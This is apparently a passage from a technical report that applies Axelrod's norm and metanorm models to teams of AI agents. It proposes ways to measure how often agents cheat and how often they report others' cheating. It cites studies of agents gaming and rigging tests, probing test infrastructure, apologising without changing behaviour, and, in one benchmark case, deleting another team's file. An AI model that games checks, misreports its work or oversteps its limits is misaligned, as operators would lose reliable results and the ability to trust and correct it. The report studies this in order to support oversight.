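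The amount of luck depends on how tied scores are handled, which Axelrod's description leaves unclear. When all scores are equal, the standard deviation is zero, so every player counts as one standard deviation above the average. Galan and Izquierdo's program therefore copied everyone twice and deleted half of the copies at random. Mahmoud and colleagues instead copied each player once when scores were tied and changed nothing else. Only 128 of their 1,000 runs (13%) collapsed. An operator can do the same by leaving a team unchanged when all its agents' scores are tied.

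The mutation rate also affects whether the norm collapses, but less consistently. Galan and Izquierdo lowered it from 1% to 0.1% per binary digit and saw the norm collapse much sooner. Mahmoud and colleagues, using their own copying rule, found that none of 1,000 runs collapsed at 0.01%, 40% collapsed at 0.1%, and eight out of ten collapsed at about 0.5%. Frequent mutation keeps producing a few bold players, and punishing them gives vengeful players an advantage before chance can remove the vengeful players. Mahmoud and colleagues don't explain why very rare mutation also protects the norm. One possible reason is that the whole group comes to share the same traits, usually vengeful ones, so chance can't change the mix until the next mutation.

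Mahmoud and colleagues found no collapse at 0.01%, but they simulated only a million generations. As *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains, any mutation lets the group reach every state from every other, so in the very long run the starting point doesn't affect how often the group is in each state. Without mutation, a group whose members all have the same traits never changes, so the starting point can decide the outcome.

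Galan and Izquierdo also tried three other ways of selecting players by score:

- A random tournament draws two players, copies the one with the higher score, and repeats this 20 times.
- A roulette wheel gives each player a chance of being copied in proportion to how far its score exceeds the lowest.
- Average selection copies every player at or above the average twice and removes the rest.

All three rules are more random than Axelrod's, and how the norm fared differed greatly between them. With random tournaments, the norm collapsed quickly, and the long-run probability of collapse was close to 1. An operator who picks agents by comparing random pairs is running this kind of tournament.

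Whether a slow collapse matters depends on how fast the agents are replaced. At Axelrod's mutation rate, the metanorms game took about 300,000 generations to approach its long-run state. A team that replaces its agents weekly would need more than 5,700 years to run that many generations, but an automated system that replaces them every minute would need about seven months. Galan and Izquierdo similarly defend long simulations by pointing out that the model doesn't specify how much real time a generation represents. The collapses caused by smaller metanorm payoffs or noisier selection are more worrying for most operators because they happen much earlier.

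### Separating the two kinds of vengefulness

Axelrod thought metanorms work only if the same trait drives both punishment and metapunishment. Otherwise a player could keep punishing violators but stop metapunishing, which saves points at no risk. Once enough players stopped metapunishing, nobody would have a reason to punish violators either. Galan and Izquierdo also considered a strong link between the two necessary for a lasting norm.

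Prietula and Conway (2009) tested this in *The evolution of metanorms* by letting readiness to punish and readiness to metapunish evolve separately. They first repeated Axelrod's experiment with 100 runs of 1,000 generations and confirmed that the metanorm greatly reduced violations. Separating the two traits made no significant difference to boldness, the number of violations or the punishment of violators. Readiness to metapunish settled about 40% lower than readiness to punish, so the players maintained the same norm with less metapunishment.

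Prietula and Conway concluded that the link is unnecessary. Their runs support this for the first thousand generations, but Galan and Izquierdo's argument concerns the long term. Even the linked version usually lasts well beyond a thousand generations, so if metapunishment slowly breaks down, as Axelrod expected, the runs may have ended too soon to show it. For a team whose agents go through a few dozen rounds of replacement, Prietula and Conway's result is more relevant than Galan and Izquierdo's argument.

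They also studied two groups of unequal strength. Violations by one group hurt only the other group, whose members could punish them. The strong group had 20 players, and each of its punishments took 9 points. The weak group had 10 players, and each of its punishments took only 3. With a single vengefulness trait, the metanorm reduced violations somewhat, but average boldness stayed above the middle of the 0-to-7 scale in both groups. When vengefulness was split into two traits that could evolve separately, the weak group's average boldness fell to 1.61. The strong group violated as much as before, and it punished the weak group's violations more than it had with a single trait.

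Something similar could happen in a coding team where a reviewer's report penalizes a cheat three times as heavily as a programmer's report. The programmers might stop cheating while the reviewers kept cheating. The team's average rate of cheating would fall, which could make it look as if everyone now kept the rule, so an operator should measure cheating separately for each role.

### Agents that learn from their own scores

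Many systems have no operator who can delete agents and copy others. Mahmoud and colleagues had in mind file-sharing networks and wireless sensors, where each participant has to change its own behaviour. When participants imitated the top scorer, the norm was in place after 100 steps but collapsed within a million, because the top scorer was often a player that had kept its points by not punishing others and had escaped metapunishment by luck. The researchers compare this to a class in which one student cheats unseen, gets the best mark and inspires everyone else to cheat in the next exam.

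Imitation also requires players to know one another's traits, which real participants usually keep private. Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues, in *Overcoming Omniscience in Axelrod's Model*, therefore designed a learning rule that relies mainly on a player's own results. Each player keeps three separate accounts:

- what it gained by violating, minus the punishments it received for that
- what it spent on punishing and metapunishing others
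- what it lost to metapunishment for ignoring violations

At the end of each round, players with a below-average total adjust their traits. In 1% of cases, a player picks new traits at random. Otherwise, it changes each trait by 1/7. It lowers its boldness if violating brought a net loss and raises it if not. It lowers its vengefulness if punishing reduced its total more than ignoring violations did, and raises it if not.

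The norm held in all 1,000 runs of a million steps, even though players could metapunish only if they had seen the original violation. Imitation always failed under that condition. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the result to small learning steps. A player that happens to pick low vengefulness can influence others only slightly, and it soon learns from metapunishment to punish again.

The way the rule handles ties probably helps too. Suppose one player commits a violation in a round and nobody sees it. The violator gains 3 points and the other 19 players lose 1 each, so the average is −0.8 and all 19 victims are below it. They have lost no points by punishing or by being metapunished, so these two accounts are tied at zero, and the rule raises vengefulness when there is a tie. A single unseen violation therefore makes nearly all its victims more willing to punish, unless their vengefulness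 is already at the maximum. It also makes them bolder, but in a vengeful group the extra boldness usually leads to punishment and soon disappears.

This is close to the provocation in Kułakowski's model, but it works through lost points and doesn't require anyone to see the violation. Mahmoud and colleagues' learners have a source of new punishers that Axelrod's players lack, so their success doesn't show that payoffs alone can sustain punishment. A fairer test would leave vengefulness unchanged in a tie.

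The rule also requires every player to know the group's average score, which Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. An LLM agent could follow a similar rule if its memory held the three accounts and the team published its average score. The agent might react to a loss by punishing more, punishing less or not changing, depending on the model and its prompt, so an operator would have to test this.

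## Networks, starting conditions and agents that always punish

In the mean-field model, every agent can see and punish every other. Most AI agents see less of their group. A code reviewer, for instance, reads only the submissions assigned to it. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* gives three reasons why real groups are rarely fully mixed: the system's design, the agents' choice of partners, and large differences in how active agents are. When agents meet only some of the others, the gradual change at the boundary b e = a c can become a jump, and the outcome can depend on how the group started.

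### How the network version works

Kułakowski and Dydejczyk put their agents on a network whose links determine who can punish whom. In one version, each agent has an average of five potential punishers, chosen at random, and the links run one way, so an agent usually can't punish the agents that can punish it.

Boldness here is simply the probability of breaking the rule. All agents start with nearly the same boldness, and their vengefulness is either 1 minus that boldness or half as much. The program then repeats these steps:

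1. It picks an agent at random. The agent breaks the rule with a probability equal to its boldness.
2. If the agent complies, its boldness drops to 0 and its vengefulness rises to 1.
3. If the agent breaks the rule, its boldness rises to 1 and its vengefulness drops to 0. The program then goes through its potential punishers one at a time, and each punishes with a probability equal to its own vengefulness.
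4. A potential punisher that declines becomes a violator too, with boldness 1 and vengefulness 0.
5. The first one that punishes ends the round. The violator's boldness falls by a fixed percentage (the severity of punishment), and the punisher's vengefulness falls by another (its cost).

Step 4 is a very strong assumption. In the coding team, an agent that opens a rigged submission and doesn't report it would then cheat on its own next task. The assumption also means there are almost no second-order free-riders (agents that keep the rule but don't punish violators), so nearly every agent ends up as either a violator or a punisher.

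### A jump that depends on the start

The final level of violation jumps when starting boldness passes a threshold, which was about 53% on one network with two-way links. With the same severity and cost of punishment, a group that started at 50% ended with hardly any violations, while a group that started at 56% ended with nearly everyone violating. But in the basic mean-field model, any group with a few punishers ends at the same level of violation wherever it starts.

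Kułakowski and Dydejczyk use the threshold to measure how strong a norm is, since a stronger norm can survive when agents start out bolder. The threshold rises with the severity of punishment and falls as punishers lose more by punishing. Kułakowski had found in *Cops or robbers* that the norm takes hold from any starting conditions when punishers lose very little, and always collapses when they lose too much, so starting conditions matter only between these extremes. Halving the agents' initial vengefulness made little difference.

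The threshold falls as agents get more potential punishers, so being watched by more agents weakens the norm, which is the opposite of what Kułakowski and Dydejczyk had expected. They suggest the cause is an avalanche, in which each agent that declines to punish becomes a violator and its own potential punishers must then decide whether to punish it.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose each potential punisher has a vengefulness of 0.3.

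| Potential punishers | Chance that one of them punishes | Average number that decline and become violators |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 97% | 2.3 |

Adding potential punishers makes punishment more likely. But if the severity is 10%, a punishment may only cut the violator's boldness from 1 to 0.9, while each agent that declines to punish goes all the way to boldness 1. When vengefulness is 0.8, the first or second agent nearly always punishes, so adding more potential punishers makes little difference.

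Without step 4, more watchers can help deter violations. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* (Sobkowicz, 2003) simulated 2,000 agents with about 5 to 20 neighbours each. The agents' strategies spread according to their payoffs, and declining to punish didn't turn anyone into a violator. Only the first neighbour to notice a violation punished it, so the chance of punishment was the one in the table's middle column, and having more neighbours strengthened the deterrent. The starting conditions hardly affected the final state, and it made little difference whether the links were random or joined close neighbours.

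An operator choosing how many agents should review each submission therefore needs to know whether reviewers that stay silent about a rigged submission later cheat more than agents that never saw one. If they do, adding reviewers could increase cheating.

### When the jump disappears

Kułakowski and Dydejczyk found that the jump occurs only with step 4. If agents can decline to punish without becoming violators, the final level of violation changes gradually with starting boldness. They admit that step 4 doesn't suit every norm, because people can be faithful in marriage and still tolerate affairs. They compare their jump with sudden changes in real statistics, such as the rise in recorded crime in Northern Ireland from at most 70,000 offences a year to about 120,000 after 1997. But they had no measurements of how much punishment harmed violators or punishers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

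The jump also disappears on directed growing networks. Agents join these networks one at a time and link to agents already there, and punishment can go only one way, either from newer agents to older ones or from older to newer. Kułakowski and Dydejczyk don't know why this removes the jump. One possible reason is that these one-way links never form a loop, so an avalanche of refusals can't return to the agents that started it.

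Very sparse networks have no jump either. In *Cops or robbers*, the jump appeared when agents had an average of two or more potential punishers, but not when the average was one. At that average, about 37% of agents have nobody who can punish them. These agents can't return to compliance once they have broken the rule, because only punishment lowers boldness.

Metanorms also depend on how many triangles of links the network contains. Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, ran Axelrod's metanorms game with 50 agents on 6,000 networks. An agent that left a violation unpunished could be metapunished only by someone linked to both it and the violator, so each metapunishment required a triangle. With the number of neighbours held fixed, more triangles made the norm more likely to hold. Adding neighbours without adding triangles made it less likely to hold,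 probably because a punisher then has more targets and each punishment lowers its own score. Letting reviewers of the same submission see one another's reports should therefore help a coding team that relies on metanorms.

### A few committed punishers matter more than a few committed violators

Rybak and colleagues used nearly the same algorithm with 4,000 agents and an average of five potential punishers each, but started the agents with boldness levels spread evenly across the whole range. They then varied how much each punishment hurt the violator and the punisher. Everyone ended up violating under some combinations and everyone ended up punishing under others, with a sharp boundary between the two.

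Next they replaced some randomly chosen agents with "guards", which always comply and always punish, or with "sinners", which always violate and never punish. With about 2.5% guards, the norm survived at noticeably higher costs of punishment. About 5% sinners had no visible effect. With larger shares of either, the sharp jump became a more gradual change.

Kułakowski's mean-field model has no committed punishers, but adding a share g of them is straightforward. They punish like other punishers and never drop out:

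dz/dt = a x − b z (y + g)

dy/dt = −c y z + e x z

The four shares x, y, z and g now add up to 1. If all the other agents violate, z is 1 − g and dz/dt is −b g (1 − g), which is negative, so violations start to fall. Collapse is therefore no longer a fixed point, however small g is.

As before, the group can come to rest with violations only if e x = c y. Combining this with the first equation gives:

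(1 − g − z) (a c / (b e) − z) = g z (c + e) / e

When a = 1, b = 0.6, c = 0.6 and e = 1, the basic model is exactly on its boundary, with 100% violators. With g = 0.05, the equation becomes z² − 2.03z + 0.95 = 0, and its only solution below 1 is z = 0.73. So 5% committed punishers lead another 22% of the group to comply.

| Punishment effect (b) | Violators with no committed punishers | With 1% | With 5% |
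|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 97% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| 0.6 (boundary) | 100% | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 51% |
| 2 | 30% | 29% | 27% |

Committed punishers make the most difference near the boundary. Far below it, punishment has so little effect that they get hardly any other agents to comply, and well above it, there are already many ordinary punishers. At the boundary, committed punishers also shorten the settling time from infinity in the basic model to about nine units when g is 0.05.

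The same method suggests why committed violators matter less. If these agents, which never reform, make up a share h of the group, the boundary becomes b e (1 − h) = a c. A share of 5% moves the boundary only from b = 0.6 to b = 0.63, and above the boundary it raises the share of violators by only five percentage points. Committed violators lead punishers to stop punishing, but they also provoke compliers into punishing, and these effects balance. Rybak and colleagues' algorithm works differently, so this explains at most part of their result.

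In the version of the model where provocation fades as violations spread, stronger punishment alone can't rescue a collapsed group. But with 2% committed punishers and a = 1, c = 0.6 and e = 1, raising b from 2.6 to 2.7 cuts violations from about 88% to 30%. Above about 4% committed punishers, this jump disappears and violations fall steeply but continuously as b rises. Rybak and colleagues' blurred line fits this pattern.

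Setting a good example without punishing may not be enough. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) looked at agents that always cooperate but don't punish. In the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating scores best if others cooperate too, everyone else suddenly began to cooperate once these agents reached a share of about 15%. There was no such tipping point in the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always scores higher. The coding team is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because rigging a test usually gains an agent credit whatever its teammates do.

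Where committed agents sit on the network can matter as much as how many there are. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* simulated 10,000 agents whose behaviour came from four language models, and measured what share of agents had to be committed to overturn an established word. On the most uneven network, the median share was 3% when committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions and 35% when they held the least connected ones. No agent in these simulations punished another or gained by breaking a rule, so the percentages don't carry over to the norm game. Still, the results suggest placing committed punishers where they can see the most other agents' work.

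An operator can instruct an agent to report every cheat and can refill its budget afterwards, but has to test whether the agent always obeys. If the operator also selects agents by score, it needs to exempt committed punishers, or selection will remove them.

### Which AI systems resemble which network

The links that matter connect each agent to the agents that can both see and punish its violations. An operator can usually identify these links from the system's permissions and logs.

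| AI system | Closest network | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A team with one shared log that everyone reads | Everyone linked to everyone | The mean-field boundary, if the group is large enough |
| Reviewers drawn at random for every task | Much the same as everyone linked | The mean-field boundary |
| Each agent has the same few reviewers throughout | Random one-way links | A jump, if silent reviewers become cheats |
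| A pipeline in which each stage checks the one before | One-way links without loops | Probably no jump, but nobody can punish the last stage |
| An open platform with a few very popular agents | Two-way links with hubs | A jump is possible, and the hubs matter most |

These are only approximate matches. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six fixed neighbours but could not punish them. Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents with hundreds of thousands of members, has a strongly hierarchical structure, so it belongs in the last row. No one has yet run the norm game on a pipeline, so the prediction for pipelines rests on their resemblance to the directed growing networks.

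### Starting trials from both sides

The most reliable way to tell a gradual boundary from a jump is to run the same system from two opposite starts. With LLM agents, the operator can change the history the agents read. Half the trials begin with a log in which most submissions are honest and agents report the few cheats, and the other half begin with a log full of unreported cheats. All other settings stay the same.

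If both sets of trials end at the same level of cheating, the group has one outcome at those settings, and the boundary is probably gradual. If they end far apart and the gap has stopped shrinking, the group has two stable outcomes. Repeating the comparison at several strengths of punishment shows where each outcome disappears.

For example, with a = 1, c = 0.6, e = 1 and b = 3, trials of the basic model end with 20% violators whether they start with few violators or near collapse. In the version where provocation fades, trials that start with few violators end at 28%, but those that start near collapse end at 100%.

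The bad start should include a few agents that comply and punish. In the basic model, a group without any such agents stays collapsed, even when adding one would be enough to revive the norm. Starting a trial from total collapse can therefore make a gradual boundary look like a jump. Trials that are too short can have the same effect if groups settle slowly near the boundary.

Averages can also hide a jump. In the setting where one of Qian's eight runs ended in compliance and the other seven did not, the average position could be mistaken for partial compliance. An operator should look at each run separately and repeat each setting often enough to see both outcomes.

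Experiments with LLM agents suggest that starting conditions may matter. The review *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a game in which twelve agents running the same model decided how much to give one another. Results varied between runs of the same model, which the experimenters attributed to sensitivity to initial conditions. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) gave agents sharing a lake either an altruistic or a selfish starting norm, and found that they tended to keep to it. But the effect on how long the lake lasted differed by model. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o, it typically lasted about 30 rounds from either start, while with DeepSeek-R1 it often lasted to the 50-round limit, especially from selfish starts. An operator who changes the model therefore has to repeat the two-sided test.

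If the test reveals two stable outcomes, a team whose norm has collapsed may need more than stronger punishment to recover. Kułakowski suggests an amnesty that lets former violators punish others for a while. With AI agents, the operator can also start the team afresh by clearing the shared log and the agents' memories, which is impossible in a human society.

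## Measuring the rates in a population of AI agents

Clearing a team's log and memories reverses a collapse only if the agents cheated because of what they had read. Agents may also cheat because of their standing instructions or their training, which clearing the log doesn't change. An operator has to know how its agents change their behaviour before it can estimate a, b, c and e.

### Three ways an AI agent changes strategy

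An agent can change its behavior in response to the text in its context window, which is the text the model can read at one time. For example, it may start reporting cheats after it sees one, and stop after it notices how much of its budget the reports have used. These changes last only while the relevant text remains in the context window.

New agents can also inherit prompts or notes from successful ones. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes this process in the twelve-agent giving game, where each agent wrote its own one-sentence strategy. After every game, the better-scoring half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. When agents could also give up resources to punish others, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat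 higher, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources.

Finally, a developer can retrain the model, or an operator can replace it with another. This changes every copy at once.

| How behaviour changes | Time it takes | What a high drop-out rate (c) would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Agents react to their context | One task or a few | Agents stop reporting after paying for a few reports |
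| Agents inherit prompts or notes | One generation of agents | Agents that report score too low to pass on their notes |
| Someone retrains or replaces the model | Often weeks or months | Each new version reports less than the last |

All four rates can differ between these processes. Suppose a penalty stops an agent from cheating for the rest of a session, but the next session starts with an empty context. Then b is high within a session and zero across sessions. If an operator measured b over an afternoon and c over several generations of agents, the ratio of b to c would not describe either process.

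Forgetting can also help the rule survive. In the basic model, the group with a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0.6 and e = 1 collapses to 100% violators. If each agent's context is cleared every ten units of time on average, and agents with an empty context comply, the group settles at about 69% violators instead. Clearing keeps producing compliers, some of which then start punishing. This works only if the cleared agents don't immediately reread a log full of unreported violations.

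### A thousand copies may count as one or two agents

The equations assume that chance differences between agents average out in a large group. Copies of one model have the same weights, however, and often make the same choice when they read the same text. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) borrows a correction from survey statistics to find how many independent agents a group is worth:

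effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between pairs of agents. The group counts as N agents if ρ is 0 and as one agent if ρ is 1.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.7 between copies of the same model, which made groups of 5 to 40 agents equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. The formula gives the same result for a thousand copies. Groups that mixed two models were equivalent to about 2.3 independent agents. These agents were making forecasts, and copies may be more or less alike when they decide whether to cheat or report.

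There is some evidence of the same problem in repeated games. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) used the minority game, in which agents choose one of two actions and those that pick the less popular one win. The stronger model's advantage shrank as more players ran it, which is consistent with its copies making the same choices.

Suppose five agents in the coding team open each submission, and each has a 20% chance of reporting a cheat. If they decide independently, 33% of cheats go unreported, compared with 80% if all five always make the same choice. The average number of reports per cheat is one in both cases, so the mean-field equations give the same predictions for both.

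Correlation also makes a large group much less stable. Among 1,000 independent agents that each report half the time, the share reporting typically varies by less than two percentage points. With a correlation of 0.7, it varies by about 42 points. That much variation could leave a team with no punishers for a while. Compliers that see cheating could still become punishers, but if every agent became a violator at once, the group could not recover in the basic model.

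### Users and developers decide which models spread

In Axelrod's game, a strategy spreads because the players that use it score well. AI agents don't reproduce, so their strategies spread when people install them, and people may do so for reasons unrelated to the game.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when users copy whichever strategies score well. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies for three games, following either a "Collective" instruction to put the group first or a "Selfish" one to put themselves first. The models then turned their strategies into code, so the simulation didn't have to query a model for every move.

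Each of 512 simulated users ran one of these strategies. After each set of games, every user looked at one randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy that peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. Each game ran 100 times for 2,000 generations, with agents playing in groups of 4 or 64. The table covers the last 100 generations. Group welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

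| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Group welfare, groups of 4 | Group welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in groups of 64. Small groups did better, probably because some of them happened to contain only Collective agents and earned so much that other users copied them. A group of 64 very rarely contains only Collective agents by chance.

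None of the games included punishment, so the experiment can't show whether agents that report cheats would survive. But punishers disappear from Axelrod's game because of the same pressure to copy whatever earns the most.

Willis and colleagues considered payoff as the only reason for choosing a model, leaving out others such as brand loyalty and the trouble of switching. Any of these could keep a low-scoring model in use, or spread a well-known one whose agents cheat a lot. The game's payoffs would then be a poor predictor of which strategy spreads. An operator should record which models its team runs, measure the rates separately for each, and measure them again after an update.

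### A penalty has to affect something the agent acts on

A fine works on people because they want to keep their money, but it is less clear what an LLM agent loses when a report reduces its credit. *In Search of Machine Normativity*, by Anagnou and Salge, argues that punishment can maintain a norm only if it affects a stake, meaning something the agent acts as if it cares about. By its definition, an agent has a stake in its budget if it behaves differently when the budget is cut or threatened, whether or not it really cares.

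An agent's stake may exist only in its context window, such as an instruction to finish with as many points as possible, or it may come from training and persist when the context changes. Most experiments supply the stake in the prompt, so their results may not carry over to agents at work. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent that is told to get a good deal while being helpful to the supplier's agent, with no score for either. A penalty in points might not change how such an agent behaves.

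Penalties that involve no points may still work on some models. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment in which models voted in a simulated meeting after hearing colleagues argue for the other side. The models yielded to their colleagues more often when the ballot was named instead of secret, or when the vote would count in a performance review. Five of the six models tested conformed in this way. This suggests that a public report could affect some agents even if it took away no credit.

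Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for a norm, which would look like this in the coding team:

1. Check whether the agents' behaviour becomes more alike over time. If it doesn't, there is no shared pattern to explain.
2. Remove the agents' ability to penalise one another, for example by making reports have no effect. If cheating then rises, the penalties were helping to keep the rule. If it doesn't, the agents may be honest because of their training or because cheating doesn't pay, or they may be keeping up a habit that penalties created earlier.
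3. Repeat the whole run many times under similar conditions. A norm, in their sense, could have turned out differently, so different runs should settle on different patterns.

The third test is stricter than an operator needs. Kułakowski's basic model always reaches the same outcome from the same rates if it starts with a few punishers, so it would fail this test even when only punishment prevents a collapse. The second test is the useful one here. Anagnou and Salge suggest that it could also be run on a replay of a real system's logs, which would avoid switching off penalties in a team doing real work.

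The removal test needs to run long enough for the rule to break down. If honest agents turn into cheaters at a rate of one per thousand tasks, 20 agents doing 50 tasks each will produce only about one new violator after the penalties stop. The operator might conclude that the team didn't need penalties when the test was just too short.

The measurement also has to capture what agents do. Anagnou and Salge warn that LLM agents may apologise for breaking a rule, promise to change, then carry on as before. If a harsher penalty produces only a longer apology, the penalty doesn't affect anything the agent has at stake, and b is zero.

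### A trial for each rate

There may not yet be a published estimate of all four rates for any one group of AI agents. Vaid measured how often agents cheat before and after seeing a cheat, and Horiguchi and colleagues recorded who punished whom, but neither estimated all four rates. Anagnou and Salge review several experiments on punishment among LLM agents and mention no such estimate. For now, operators have to run their own trials to estimate the rates.

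The rates describe lasting changes in behaviour. An agent that cheats on 5% of its tasks at random, and is no more likely to cheat after doing so, hasn't become a violator in the model's sense. The operator should therefore check whether agents cheat more often on the task after a cheat than on the task after honest work. Vaid found that behaviour can carry over in this way. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. The chained tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) would suit this kind of check.

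Next, the operator uses a few test tasks to sort agents into violators, punishers and compliers. Each agent gets a problem on which it would benefit from cheating and a teammate's rigged submission to review. The operator classifies the agent by whether it cheats and whether it reports the submission. If many agents do both, the overlapping model applies instead.

Each rate then needs its own trial and a control that differs in only one respect.

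| Rate | Trial | Control | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation rate (a) | Compliers work with a log of honest submissions | The same tasks, with nothing to gain by cheating | Agents that start cheating |
| Punishment effect (b) | A report takes credit from an agent that has just cheated | The same cheat goes unreported | Agents that return to honest work |
| Punisher drop-out rate (c) | Punishers pay to report a cheat | Reporting is free | Agents that don't report the next cheat |
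| Provocation rate (e) | Compliers see a cheat that nobody has punished | They see an honest submission instead | Agents that report the next cheat |

Vaid built controls of this kind by changing only the label on a teammate's cheat in the record, from accepted to rejected. In the provocation trial, the log has to show that the cheat went unpunished, because Kułakowski attributes new punishers to irritation at unpunished cheating. Some compliers will copy the cheat, so the operator should count them separately.

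The prompt must stay the same while the rates are being measured. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. The strictest prompt warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, and it cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But in four models, stricter wording increased cheating. The models also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure, so counting only web searches would have exaggerated the improvement.

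### From counts to the boundary

The first step in getting a rate from a trial is to subtract the control group's share from the trial group's share. The difference is the probability that one event, such as one report, changes an agent's behaviour. We call these probabilities p(a), p(b), p(c) and p(e).

Temptation acts on every task, so a is p(a) per task, provided p(a) is small. The operator should divide the number of agents that start cheating by the number of tasks they did up to that point, because an agent that already cheats can't start again.

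The other three rates also depend on how often agents meet. Let f be the number of cheats an agent would notice per task if all its teammates cheated. If every agent reviews about as much work as others review of its own, f is also the number of teammates that notice each of its cheats. Then b = f × p(b), c = f × p(c) and e = f × p(e). Putting these into the ratio that decides between collapse and rule-keeping gives:

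b e / (a c) = f × p(b) × p(e) / (p(a) × p(c))

The meeting frequency f is a factor of both b and e in the numerator but only of c in the denominator, so one f remains after cancelling. Doubling the number of reviewers per submission therefore doubles the ratio if the four probabilities stay the same. The probabilities may change, for instance if reviewers that stay silent go on to cheat.

If many cheats in the control group start complying without being reported, something other than punishment is bringing them back to compliance, much as clearing the context does for some agents. If many punishers in the control group stop reporting even when it doesn't lower their payoff, that loss isn't what makes them stop, and the version of the model with constant drop-out is probably more accurate.

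### An example with invented counts

All the counts in this example are invented. An operator runs the four trials on the coding team's model and gets these results:

| What the agents did | Trial | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers started cheating, per task | 66 of 2,000 | 6 of 2,000 | 3% |
| Violators returned to honest work | 128 of 400 | 8 of 400 | 30% |
| Punishers stopped reporting | 84 of 400 | 4 of 400 | 20% |
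| Compliers started reporting | 24 of 400 | 4 of 400 | 5% |

Two teammates review each submission. In a separate check, agents noticed 160 of 400 planted cheats, or 40%, so f is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The rates per task are a = 0.03, b = 0.24, c = 0.16 and e = 0.04. The ratio of b × e to a × c is therefore 0.0096 / 0.0048 = 2.0. The basic model predicts that the team will settle at 50% violators, 40% compliers and 10% punishers.

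The uncertainty in the 2.0 comes from the standard errors of the estimates used to calculate it. The operator divides each standard error by its estimate to get a relative error, which is 14% for p(a), 8% for p(b), 10% for p(c), 26% for p(e) and 6% for f. When quantities are multiplied or divided, their squared relative errors approximately add up, so the total relative error is 33%. To get the 95% range, the operator divides and multiplies 2.0 by e^(1.96 × 0.33), which is about 1.9 (here e is the mathematical constant 2.718). The range is about 1.05 to 3.8, so the team seems to be just inside the rule-keeping phase.

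But this assumes that the observations are independent, and they may not be if the operator gives each task to ten copies of the model. Of the violators that received a report, 32% returned to honest work, so two independent violators would behave alike 56% of the time (0.32² + 0.68²). If two copies on the same task behave alike 65% of the time, their correlation is (0.65 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.2.

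With ten copies per task and a correlation of 0.2 between copies in every trial, the variance of each estimate is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be if the copies were independent. The relative error of the ratio rises from 33% to 55%, and the 95% range widens to between 0.68 and 5.8, so the team could end up anywhere from total collapse to 83% compliance.

Adding new tasks would narrow this range, but running another thousand copies on the same tasks would barely change it. With one copy on each task, the range returns to 1.05 to 3.8. More than half of the remaining uncertainty comes from p(e), so the provocation trial is the best one to enlarge. If it ran on 1,600 different tasks in each group and gave the same percentages, the range would narrow to 1.25 to 3.2.

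An operator can avoid the crude assumption of a single correlation by resampling the tasks. A program draws tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the copies that attempted each one. It recalculates the ratio from this new sample, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. If some samples give a provocation rate of zero or less, the data can't rule out that the agents never respond to violations.

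Even if the ratio is measured precisely at 2.0, this team could still collapse, because the ratio must be at least 4 in the version of the model where provocation fades as cheating spreads. The operator can check whether that version applies by repeating the provocation trial with logs in which 10%, 50% and 90% of submissions are rigged. It applies if far fewer agents start reporting at 90% than at 10%.

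The last step is to run the whole team and check whether cheating settles near 50%, as the rates predict. At these rates the settling time is about 57 tasks per agent, so a run of 200 tasks would bring the team most of the way to that level. If cheating settles far from it, something is missing from the model, or the agents behave differently in a team than in the separate trials.

### Temptation differs greatly between models

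Temptation has the most public data of the four rates. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

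The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. We can see what effect such differences could have by using some of these rates as the temptation rate in the example and keeping the invented values of b, c and e.

| Model | Cheating rate | b e divided by a c | Predicted violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7.5 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.5 | 68% |
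| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.75 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 0.43 | 100% |
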